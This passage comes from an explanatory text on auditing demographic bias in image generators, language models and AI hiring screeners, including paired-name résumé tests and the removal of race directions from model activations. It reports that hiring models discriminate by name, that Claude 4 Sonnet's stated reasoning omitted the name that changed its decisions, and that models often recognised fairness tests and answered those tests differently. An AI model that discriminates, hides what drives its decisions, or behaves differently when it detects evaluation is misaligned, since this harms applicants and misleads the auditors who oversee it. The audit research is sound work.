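About two-thirds of the apparent amplification disappears by the last row. The remainder is statistically indistinguishable from zero for the "face" and "smiling" prompts, but not for the other two. Version 1.5 followed the same pattern, with the average falling from 12.07 to 3.59.

Seshadri and colleagues then removed the mismatch altogether by using the training captions as prompts. Average amplification was only 0.68 points. Some of this agreement is expected because some captions specify gender, and the model drew the right gender for 98% of those. Captions that don't mention gender are a better test, and for them amplification was 2.05 points, which is small but more than chance would explain. The model was trained on these captions, however, so it may match the data less closely for new captions in the same style.

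### Occupations left out of the average

The formula ignores the direction of a skew. Women made up 65.2% of the supervisors in the training sample and 18.3% of those generated with the "face" prompt. The formula gives 31.7 − 15.2 = 16.5 points, although women's share fell by 47 points. Seshadri and colleagues left such cases out of their averages because the skew had reversed rather than been amplified.

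Five occupations (assistant, author, dentist, painter and supervisor) reversed with every prompt and both versions, and others reversed with some prompts. Women made up 30.2% of the surgeons in the training sample, 82.5% of those generated with the "face" prompt and 15.6% of those generated with the "portrait" prompt. The reversals are among the largest differences between the model and its data, but they can't be seen in the falling averages. Seshadri and colleagues don't explain them and call for more research.

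The study used CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text, to assign gender, and kept only pictures with a single face and a confident classification. CLIP's labels matched the majority judgment of seven people on 98% of 200 pictures, so labeling errors probably don't account for much of the 12.57 points of amplification. Stable Diffusion also uses part of CLIP to interpret prompts, and CLIP's training data are not public. LAION is therefore only part of the data that shaped the generator, and some of the remaining amplification could come from the data used to train CLIP.

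### What users see

These corrections don't change the generated pictures. People do type short prompts, and with each of the study's four prompts, at least 97% of version 1.4's pictures of engineers showed men. A user who wants varied pictures has the same problem whether the model added the skew or copied it from the training data. The distinction matters more to a developer looking for a remedy. Seshadri and colleagues suggest rewriting training captions to resemble the prompts people use, which someone who blamed the model alone might not consider.

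Other researchers use "amplification" when comparing a model's images with the real workforce. *Easily Accessible Text-to-Image Generation Amplifies Demographic Stereotypes at Large Scale* (2022) reported that prompts naming occupations amplified racial and gender disparities. In *How I Met Your Bias*, Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues (2025) object that comparing generated images with real-world statistics cannot show whether the model amplified the bias in its training data or merely repeated it.

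In *Newer Is Not Fairer*, Gupta and Brown (2026) compared 8,000 images of 20 occupations, generated by four versions of Stable Diffusion, with US workforce data. They classified 76.4% of the images as showing men. Women's share of the images averaged 20 to 31 percentage points below their share of the workforce, depending on the version. The gap grew from version 1.5 to SDXL, then shrank in SD 3 Medium.

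Their figures are hard to reconcile with the earlier ones. They report that men made up 76% to 83% of the teachers in the three older versions, including 1.5, while Seshadri and colleagues found that women made up 58% to 87% of version 1.5's teachers. Hairdressers also differed, with nearly all women in one study and mostly men in the other. The prompts were not the same, but both sets included a request for a picture of someone at work, so wording seems unlikely to explain all of the differences.

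The gender classifier is a more likely cause. Gupta and Brown used DeepFace, a classifier trained mainly on real photographs. One of the two researchers checked its answers on 50 images and found 48 correct, but a sample that small could easily miss errors concentrated in a few occupations. The 76.4% figure is uncertain until someone runs both classifiers on the same pictures.

### The same comparison in text

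Researchers can make similar comparisons for language models when developers publish the training text, as the Allen Institute for AI does for its OLMo models. In *How Far Can Bias Go?*, Thaler, Köksal and colleagues (2024) searched Dolma, the training text for the first OLMo, for 220 occupations and counted male and female words in the same sentences. Only 28 occupations appeared more often with female words than with male words. The researchers then had three versions of the model write more than 3 million texts about people in these jobs.

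Women appeared even less often in texts by the base model, which was trained only on Dolma, than in Dolma itself. Further training reversed this. In architecture and engineering, women's share was about 19% in Dolma, 12% in the base model's texts and 70% in those of OLMo Instruct, a version with extra training on sample answers and on pairs of better and worse ones. Across all occupations, the average distance from an even split was 25 points in both Dolma and OLMo Instruct's texts, but in most occupations the skew was towards men in Dolma and towards women in OLMo Instruct's texts.

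The base model's apparent amplification may come partly from a difference in counting methods. Thaler and colleagues counted gendered words sentence by sentence in Dolma, but they classified the model's output as whole texts and discarded any that mentioned both genders. Suppose a model copied its data perfectly, every text mentioned two people, and each person independently had a 20% chance of being a woman. Both people would be women in 4% of texts and both men in 64%. Discarding the mixed texts would reduce women's share from 20% to 4/68, or about 6%, so a perfect copy would look like strong amplification. Real texts often follow one person throughout, so the actual distortion is probably smaller.

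The effect of the extra training data was also hard to predict from the data themselves. In the sample answers, 61% of the gendered words near occupations were male, yet the model trained on them wrote about women more often than before. Thaler and colleagues suggest that these answers helped because they were more balanced than Dolma. The prompts also changed, because the base model completed sentences while the later versions answered questions.

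Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026), in *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, found a similar shift in OLMo 3. They asked four successive versions for stories about people in 15 occupations without specifying a gender. Compared with the base model, the odds that the person was a woman were 2.31 times as high after training on sample answers, 2.77 times as high after training on preferences and 3.14 times as high after a final stage of reinforcement learning. Odds 3.14 times as high would raise a 50% chance to 76%.

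In the sample answers, female words were 7.7% more common than male ones overall, but most of the 15 occupations appeared mainly with men. Gadhia and colleagues conclude that neither count explains the shift. An auditor who counted only the occupations would have predicted a shift in the wrong direction. Here too, the base model received a differently worded prompt, which could explain some of the first jump. The three later versions shared a prompt, but their uncertainty ranges overlap, so the rise from 2.31 to 3.14 is less certain.

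Other evidence shows that the original training text matters a good deal. Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, used pairs of sentences such as one that calls Italians lazy and one that calls them diligent. They measured how strongly the text links two words with

PMI(a, b) = log [P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))],

which is positive when the words appear together more often than chance would predict. Where the text linked "Italy" more strongly with "lazy" than with "diligent", the models tended to prefer the stereotyped sentence. The relationship was absent before training and appeared within the first 2,000 steps. This comparison is fairer than most, since it uses the same words on both sides and adjusts for how common they are.

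Yahia and colleagues found that models trained on one mixture of two text collections scored higher for bias than models trained on either collection alone. The models preferred the stereotype in 61.0% of cases with Dolma alone, 61.9% with DCLM-Baseline alone, and 63.5% with a mixture that was three-quarters DCLM-Baseline. Chance may explain some of the difference, since the same score had a standard deviation of 0.84 points across ten smaller models that differed only in their random seed. On another test, changing the seed changed the overall score by up to 3.9 points and the score for stereotypes about physical appearance by up to 19.4.

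### Settings, classifiers and correlations

Image generators have a further source of variation, because the user can change their settings after training. Stable Diffusion starts from random noise and removes it in steps. At each step it calculates a direction s(x, y) that takes the prompt y into account and a direction s(x) that does not, then moves along

s(x, y) + w · (s(x, y) − s(x)).

A larger w pushes a picture of a lawyer, for example, further towards whatever distinguishes pictures of lawyers from pictures in general. If most lawyers in the training images are men, it can also push the picture towards showing a man.

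Roos and colleagues tested this on a generator trained on faces, where most of the young people were women and most of the old people were men. With a low w and few steps, the generated faces had a weaker link between age and gender than the training faces. With a high w, the same model produced faces with a stronger link than the training faces. In Stable Diffusion 2.1, changing only the number of steps varied the share of men among generated lawyers from 94.9% to 98.7%. Roos and colleagues did not call this amplification, because they had no baseline from LAION that accounted for the difference between captions and prompts.

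Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Analysis in Unconditional Image Generative Models*, avoided both prompts and w by training generators that produce pictures like their training images. They used the same classifier to label real and generated celebrity faces. The frequency of attributes changed by an average of 0.71 percentage points for a group that included "male", and by at least 3.25 points for attributes such as "young" and "smiling". Many faces are close to the classifier's dividing line for these latter attributes, so a slight change in the pictures moves many of them across it. The small change for gender is consistent with the corrected results for Stable Diffusion, but it concerns the overall share of men, not how often men are shown in particular jobs.

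*Unmasking LAION-5B* (2026) found matching biases in the training images with two classifiers, DeepFace and FairFace. This agreement makes the findings about the training images more credible, but it does not show that DeepFace is accurate on generated images.

A strong correlation can also falsely suggest that a model reproduces its data. Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025, *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*) labelled the gender of nearly 200 million people in an earlier LAION collection. For each of more than 2,000 social categories, including many jobs, they compared women's share in the training pictures with their share in pictures from Stable Diffusion. A straight line accounted for about 64% of the variation. The data are therefore a good guide to which categories will have more women than others. But the fit does not show whether the model preserves women's share, because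 a straight line would fit perfectly even if the model halved that share in every category, for example from 60% to 30% and from 20% to 10%.

### Rules for a fair comparison

Anyone who compares a model with its training data can avoid most of these mistakes by following a few rules:

- Say whether the baseline is the training data, the real population or an even split.
- Choose training examples whose wording resembles the prompts, and repeat the comparison with several prompts.
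- Count people in the same way on both sides, and have human judges check the classifier on real and generated examples from every category.
- Report the generation settings and try more than one.
- Publish women's and men's shares for each occupation, including any whose skew reversed, alongside the average.
- Before attributing a difference to the data, compare it with the differences between training runs that vary only in their seed.

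## Auditing a hiring model whose training data is closed

Employers already use language models to screen job applications. Most companies that sell these models don't publish their training text, so outsiders can't compare it with a model's outputs. They can still send the model applications and record its answers to find out whether it treats applicants differently. If two different training sets produced the same model, applicants would get the same decisions either way.

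### An outside test of face classifiers

Researchers tested closed commercial systems in this way well before employers used language models. In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) examined three programs, from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++, that classify people in photographs as men or women. The companies' documentation did not identify the training data.

Existing test sets contained few people with dark skin. People with lighter skin made up 79.6% of one US government set and 86.2% of a set made for testing gender classifiers. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore built their own test set from official photographs of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. Of these people, 46.4% had darker skin and 44.6% were women. The table shows the percentage of each group that the programs misclassified.

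| Program | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8 | 6.0 | 1.7 | 0.0 |
| Face++ | 34.5 | 0.7 | 6.0 | 0.8 |
| IBM | 34.7 | 12.0 | 7.1 | 0.3 |

The paper defines these rates as shares of the people a program *labelled* as women or men. The table instead treats them as shares of the actual women and men, because only that reading fits the make-up of the test set. IBM's program classified 87.9% of all the photographs correctly, but that overall figure does not show that it misclassified a third of the darker-skinned women.

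The European photographs tended to be sharper than the African ones, which could have caused the gap. To check this, Buolamwini and Gebru looked at South Africa alone, where the photographs were consistent and the members had a wide range of skin types. Microsoft's program misclassified 23.8% of the darker-skinned women there and nobody else. Only 91 of the South African members had lighter skin, but the result makes it unlikely that photo quality explains the whole gap.

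Buolamwini and Gebru suggest that darker skin may be correlated with face shapes or ways of presenting gender that were rare in the companies' training data. They had not seen those data, so this was a guess, but the error rates they measured don't depend on whether it was right.

The cause of such gaps can stay unknown for a long time. According to *Exploring Causes of Demographic Variations In Face Recognition Accuracy*, news coverage often confused the gender classifiers with face recognition. In 2019, a US standards agency measured differences between groups in face recognition but listed the analysis of cause and effect under "what we did not do". Later experiments on mugshots of Black men found no clear evidence that darker skin itself causes false matches.

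### Two names on the same résumé

It is easy to change the name on a résumé and leave everything else the same. Economists have long tested human employers by sending out invented applications under different names. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) bases its own experiment on two American ones. In 2004, Bertrand and Mullainathan found that résumés with distinctively white names got 50% more callbacks than résumés with distinctively Black names. In 2022, Kline, Rose and Walters sent about 83,000 applications to 108 large companies and found a gap of 1.6 percentage points.

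A human employer who received the same résumé twice under different names would become suspicious. An auditor can send a language model both versions in separate sessions, so each résumé serves as its own comparison. Suppose an auditor does this with 1,000 résumés, using a white name and a Black name for each, and gets these results:

| | Passes under the Black name | Fails under the Black name |
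|---|---|---|
| Passes under the white name | 460 | 80 |
| Fails under the white name | 50 | 410 |

The model passes 540 résumés under white names and 510 under Black names, a gap of 3 percentage points. The 870 résumés that got the same answer twice reveal nothing about which group the model favours. If the names made no difference, each of the other 130 would be equally likely to fall either way, like a coin toss. The difference between heads and tails in 130 tosses has a standard deviation of √130, or about 11.4, so

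z = (80 − 50)/√(80 + 50) = 30/√130 ≈ 2.6.

By McNemar's test, chance alone would produce a difference this large, in either direction, slightly less than 1% of the time. The 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from about 0.8 to 5.2 points. An auditor who treated the results as 2,000 unrelated applications would get a z of only 1.3 and would probably report no gap. Pairing helps because it removes the large differences between résumés from the comparison.

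When the name changed, 130 decisions changed too, far more than a gap of 3 points might suggest. Some of these changes could be random, since a model may answer the same question differently each time. Sending each résumé twice under the *same* name would show how often that happens. Even if the 130 changes split evenly, leaving a gap of zero, the model might still favour white names for sales jobs and Black names for nursing.

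The auditor also needs many names for each group. With only one name per group, z would be just as large if the model gave lower scores to the name "Greg" itself, regardless of group.

The paired test measures how much the model's output depends on an applicant's group. It doesn't use recorded outcomes, so it avoids the kind of faulty labels that misled the nursing service, but it can't measure differences in error rates between groups.

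### Language models that screen résumés

Gao and colleagues gave 14 language models 6,006 real job postings, with four pairs of invented candidates for each posting. The candidates in each pair had the same education, work history, age and sex, and differed only in name. The model had to answer yes or no to whether each candidate should get a phone interview.

GPT-3.5 Turbo, released in 2023, answered yes only to the white name in 953 of 24,024 pairs and only to the Black name in 443. The difference of 510 pairs is a gap of 2.12 percentage points, with a z-score of nearly 14. Because the four pairs for each posting are not independent, Gao and colleagues also resampled whole postings to calculate an interval, which ran from 1.82 to 2.43 points.

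None of the 13 later models significantly favoured white names. Nine favoured Black names, by between 0.37 points (Gemini 2.5 Flash) and 3.01 points (Llama 3.1 8B), though two of those results are no longer significant after a correction for testing multiple models. The other four showed no clear gap. Changing the name changed Llama's answer in 3,643 pairs, about 15% of the total, but roughly four-fifths of those changes cancelled out because they went in opposite directions.

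Gao and colleagues found a similar pattern for sex. GPT-3.5 Turbo favoured men by 1.92 points, while 10 of the 12 later models favoured women, by up to 5.80 points. They describe these results as a reversal between generations of models. However, GPT-3.5 Turbo is the only one of the 14 models they tested that dates from 2023, so the evidence that earlier models favoured men comes from that model alone.

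Karvonen and Marks (2025) found larger gaps in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*. They used real résumés from information technology, changed the names, and instructed the models not to discriminate. With short prompts, the models had almost no gap. They then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. With Meta's details, the gap for Mistral Small 24B rose from 2 to 11 points in favour of Black candidates, and the gaps for GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash were between 6 and 9 points. The largest average gap in any setting was 12 points. Whenever these details produced a gap, it favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men.

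Other results point the opposite way. In 2024, researchers at the University of Washington had three models rank résumés, and white-associated names ranked higher 85% of the time and female-associated names only 11%. GeekWire's *AI overwhelmingly prefers white and male job candidates* reports more than 3 million combinations of job, race and gender. Unlike models that answer questions, these models scored how closely a résumé's text resembled a job description. The 85% measures how often white-associated names scored higher, not by how much, so a tiny but consistent difference in scores could produce it.

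Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, found almost no difference between racial groups in either direction. They tested five recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, on hiring, lending and medical triage. The models gave each application a score from 1 to 5, made a yes-or-no decision about it, and ranked it against three others. None of the 36 planned comparisons between racial groups remained significant after correction for the number of tests. In hiring, Black names scored 0.047 points higher than white ones, with an interval from 0.002 to 0.092.

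| Audit | Models | Task | Result for race |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Washington, 2024 | Three open models | Rank résumés by similarity to the job | White names ahead 85% of the time |
| Gao and colleagues | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Yes or no | 2.12 points in favour of white names |
| Gao and colleagues | 13 later models | Yes or no | From no clear gap to 3.01 points in favour of Black names |
| Karvonen and Marks | Commercial and open models from 2025 and earlier | Yes or no, with company details | Up to 12 points in favour of Black names |
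| Vohra and Ravikiran | Five models from 2026 | Yes or no | 0.2 points in favour of white names, not significant |

Newer models alone do not explain the last result. Both 2026 audits included Qwen3.5-397B, which favoured Black names by 1.04 points in the larger audit, though Vohra and Ravikiran's figure is an average over five models. They also used only 12 hiring profiles, each paired with 40 names. If a model always accepted seven strong profiles and always rejected five weak ones, it would accept 58% of applications and the names would have no effect. The actual rate was 56%, which is consistent with this explanation but doesn't confirm it.

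A gap in a model's recommendations can matter even when a person makes the final choice. In another University of Washington study, 528 people selected candidates with and without recommendations from simulated AI systems. They showed little bias on their own, but they followed biased recommendations when they received them.

### Whether the training text would have predicted the direction

Gao and colleagues suggest that GPT-3.5 Turbo reproduced a preference for white names found in the text it first learned from. They also suggest that further training, meant to make models helpful and inoffensive, then pushed later models towards Black names and more recently towards neutrality. If so, someone who surveyed the original text would have predicted the direction of the bias correctly for GPT-3.5 Turbo but wrongly for most of the other models.

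This explanation is plausible and fits the OLMo models, which wrote about women more often after further training. But Gao and colleagues did not compare any hiring model before and after further training. Someone could test the explanation by making that comparison with the same résumés, without seeing any of the training text.

A data survey might do better if it included the data used in further training, although counting occupations in the sample answers used to train OLMo 3 would also have suggested the wrong direction.

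Karvonen and Marks's results are harder to predict from any survey of training data. When the prompt included details about Meta and required an immediate yes or no, three commercial models showed a clear racial gap. The gap disappeared when the models had to explain their reasoning first, and returned when the prompt also told them to "only accept candidates in the top 10%". (For this last test, Karvonen and Marks used an older version of Claude Sonnet because Claude 4 Sonnet rejected almost everyone.) A model's training data stay the same whatever the prompt, so a single measure of bias in the data could not have predicted all of these results.

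Even the prompt is a poor guide to a model's bias. Karvonen and Marks gave models Meta's description of its culture, which includes phrases about welcoming people from all backgrounds. The models favoured Black candidates by about the same margin after the researchers removed those phrases, although the phrases had seemed an obvious reason for the preference.

### Reading a group from a model and removing it

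A paired test shows that the name affects the decision, but not what happens inside the model. A researcher can train a simple classifier, called a probe, to guess an applicant's race from a language model's internal activations. If the probe succeeds, the model encodes race but may not use it in its decisions. To test whether it does, the researcher has to remove that information and see whether the decisions change.

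Karvonen and Marks did this with four models whose developers publish the weights but not the training text. Using a separate set of invented scenarios, they averaged each model's internal numbers for Black and for white people. The difference between the two averages, after some rescaling, gives a direction u of length 1. While the model was screening résumés, they replaced each internal list of numbers v with

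v′ = v − (v · u − b)u,

where b is the midpoint between the two groups' averages along u. Since v′ · u always equals b, every applicant then has the same value in that direction. They made the same change for gender.

The gaps usually fell below 1 point and always below 2.5, so the models had been using something that lay along those directions. The models' scores on a general knowledge test fell by 0.1 to 3.7 points. In settings that had shown no gap, average acceptance rates changed by at most 1.8 points.

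The same experiments suggest why a successful probe would not have been enough. The directions came from short scenarios like those in which the models had shown almost no gap, so the models probably encoded race in those scenarios too, even though race changed few of their decisions.

Removing a direction can also mislead. The direction might encode something besides race, such as the social class a name suggests, in which case removing it would change decisions for another reason. A model could also store race in a more complicated form that survives the removal. One result makes the racial interpretation more convincing. When Karvonen and Marks took the names off the résumés and added membership of a college's alumni network, the models favoured graduates of Howard and Morehouse, which are historically Black colleges, over graduates of Georgetown and Emory. Removing the directions they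 had derived from other texts greatly reduced this gap as well.

Asking a model for its reasons is no substitute for testing its decisions. Claude 4 Sonnet's decision depended on the name for 63 résumés, but its written reasoning never mentioned race or gender.

### What the auditor has to get right

An auditor can set aside the training data but still has to consider the evaluation data, including which jobs it covers. Karvonen and Marks used résumés from one field, and Gao and colleagues used entry-level jobs with words such as "analyst" or "assistant" in the title. Neither result is much evidence of how a model would treat nurses or lorry drivers. Both audits also usually left out the full job description, which a real employer would provide.

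The résumés should include many borderline cases, since a name is unlikely to change the decision on an excellent or hopeless applicant. They also have to be the same for every group, which is easy to get wrong. In one of Vohra and Ravikiran's extra tests, new wording seemed to lower the scores of Black names by 0.32 points relative to white ones. They then noticed that the two groups had received different applications, and that the ones with Black names had scored lower even before the wording changed. When they compared the same applications, the difference shrank to 0.01.

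Names can suggest class, age or foreign birth as well as race and sex, and Vohra and Ravikiran point out that their design cannot separate the first three from race. A model may also fail to associate a name with the intended group, which would make a real preference look smaller than it is.

The way an auditor presents the applications also matters. When Vohra and Ravikiran showed the models four copies of one application under names from different racial groups, the models always ranked them as equal. They did the same when the copies differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood, so the ties are not evidence about race in particular. When asked to explain in their own words what such a request was for, the models described it as a test of fairness or bias 89% of the time, but only 2% of the time when the applications varied in quality. With the varied applications, being listed first improved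 a candidate's rank by 0.11 places, which was at least as large as any racial difference the researchers measured in the rankings. An auditor who always listed white names first could therefore mistake an effect of order for an effect of race.

It still matters whether the training data contain the test. The names that Gao and colleagues used come from lists published with famous studies of discrimination, and a model that learned from discussions of those studies might treat these names differently from the names of ordinary applicants. Nobody can rule this out while the training data are closed, but an auditor could repeat the test with names that no such study has used.

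An auditor who reports no gap should also report the smallest gap the test could have reliably detected. Vohra and Ravikiran added artificial disparities to their triage rankings and checked whether their method recovered them. The method measured a disparity of 0.50 places as 0.48, but it could not reliably distinguish a disparity of 0.10 places from zero.

### Accents and interviews

Some employers interview applicants by voice, which can reveal an accent that a résumé would not. *VIBE* (2026) tested models that take speech as input, using recordings of people with different first languages reading prepared sentences aloud. It scored how much each model's answers differed between accents. On one collection of recordings, the average score was 8.25 when the models gave advice but only 1.97 when they reviewed job candidates, so an auditor who tested only one of these tasks would misjudge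 the other. The models ranked similarly from least to most biased on a second collection.

These tests are less tightly controlled than the résumé audits because each speaker has one accent, so comparing accents means comparing speakers who may also differ in age, pace or microphone. The first collection had only 24 speakers, so a few unusual voices could affect the result. *Bias in the Ear of the Listener* (2026) found that speech models were fairly robust to speakers' accents and gender but very sensitive to the language of the question and the order of the answer options.

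The content of an interview is even harder to hold constant. *Invisible Filters* compared language models' scores for 100 interview transcripts from British job seekers and 100 from Indian ones, and the Indian transcripts consistently received lower scores. This output gap doesn't establish group dependence, because the applicants gave different answers, and some answers may have been better than others.

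### Stating what the audit found

In the example with 1,000 résumés, the audit supports the claim that the model responds to the names and favours white names on these résumés by about 3 points. It doesn't identify the cause, because the original training text, the further training or the employer's prompt could each have produced the four numbers in the table.

The audit also does not show whether the training data represented people fairly, since a representative dataset and a skewed one could lead to the same gap. It does not show which remedy would work either, but a developer can test remedies without knowing the cause. Karvonen and Marks closed most of the gaps they found without changing or seeing the training data.

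A short scope statement can make these limits clear to readers. For the example, it could read:

The auditors tested version 2 of the model in November 2026 on 1,000 résumés for entry-level office jobs. Using the employer's usual prompt and settings, they submitted each résumé once under a distinctively white name and once under a distinctively Black name, each chosen at random from a list of 50. The model passed 54% of the résumés under white names and 51% under Black names, a gap of 3 percentage points (95% interval 0.8 to 5.2). The result applies only to these names, jobs, résumés and settings. The auditors did not examine the training data and drew no conclusion about whether the data were representative, what caused the gap or how to remove it. They also did not test whether the model selects the best applicants or how it treats real applicants, whose résumés differ in more than their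 names.

The statement should include the version number and settings, because a new model or a longer prompt can change the result. Readers also should not apply the result to other products. According to Gao and colleagues, a federal judge in California ruled in June 2026 that the software company Workday must face class-action claims that its screening algorithms discriminated against Black applicants, women and older workers. An audit in which a chatbot favours Black and female applicants is not evidence against those claims, because Workday's software is a different system.

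### New York City's Local Law 144

Article 10 of the EU AI Act regulates the data behind a hiring system, but New York City's Local Law 144 regulates the testing of its results. Since July 2023, an employer in the city that uses an automated tool to help choose whom to hire or promote has needed an independent bias audit of the tool from within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results. For a tool that selects applicants, the auditor calculates

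impact ratio = selection rate of a group / selection rate of the most-selected group

for each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and combinations of the two. This is an output gap expressed as a ratio, and the auditor can calculate it without the training data. The law sets no minimum ratio, so a tool can have a very low one and still comply.

An impact ratio measures something different from a paired test. If the applicants in one group have less experience on average, the ratio can be low even though changing the name on a résumé never changes a decision. The ratio can also be 1 when a tool favours one group's names, if that group's weaker résumés cancel out the advantage.

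Pooling results from different jobs can also hide a gap. Suppose a tool passes 80% of white and 60% of Asian applicants for one job, and 40% of white and 20% of Asian applicants for another. If three-quarters of the Asian applicants apply for the first job and three-quarters of the white applicants apply for the second, the tool passes half of each group overall. The pooled ratio of Asian to white pass rates is 1, although the ratios for the two jobs are 0.75 and 0.5.

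Earlier audits of pymetrics, a hiring platform that assesses applicants for employers, found no significant racial disparities because they looked at the results in aggregate, the journalist Ryan General (2026) reports in *AI hiring tool disproportionately screened out Asian applicants, study finds*. A study led by Stanford researchers instead compared selection rates for each position. It found that about 29,000 more applications from Asian job seekers would have advanced if the platform had selected them at the same rate as the most-selected racial group for each position.

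Enforcement of the New York law has been weak. In December 2025, the state comptroller reported that the city department responsible had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible cases among the same companies.
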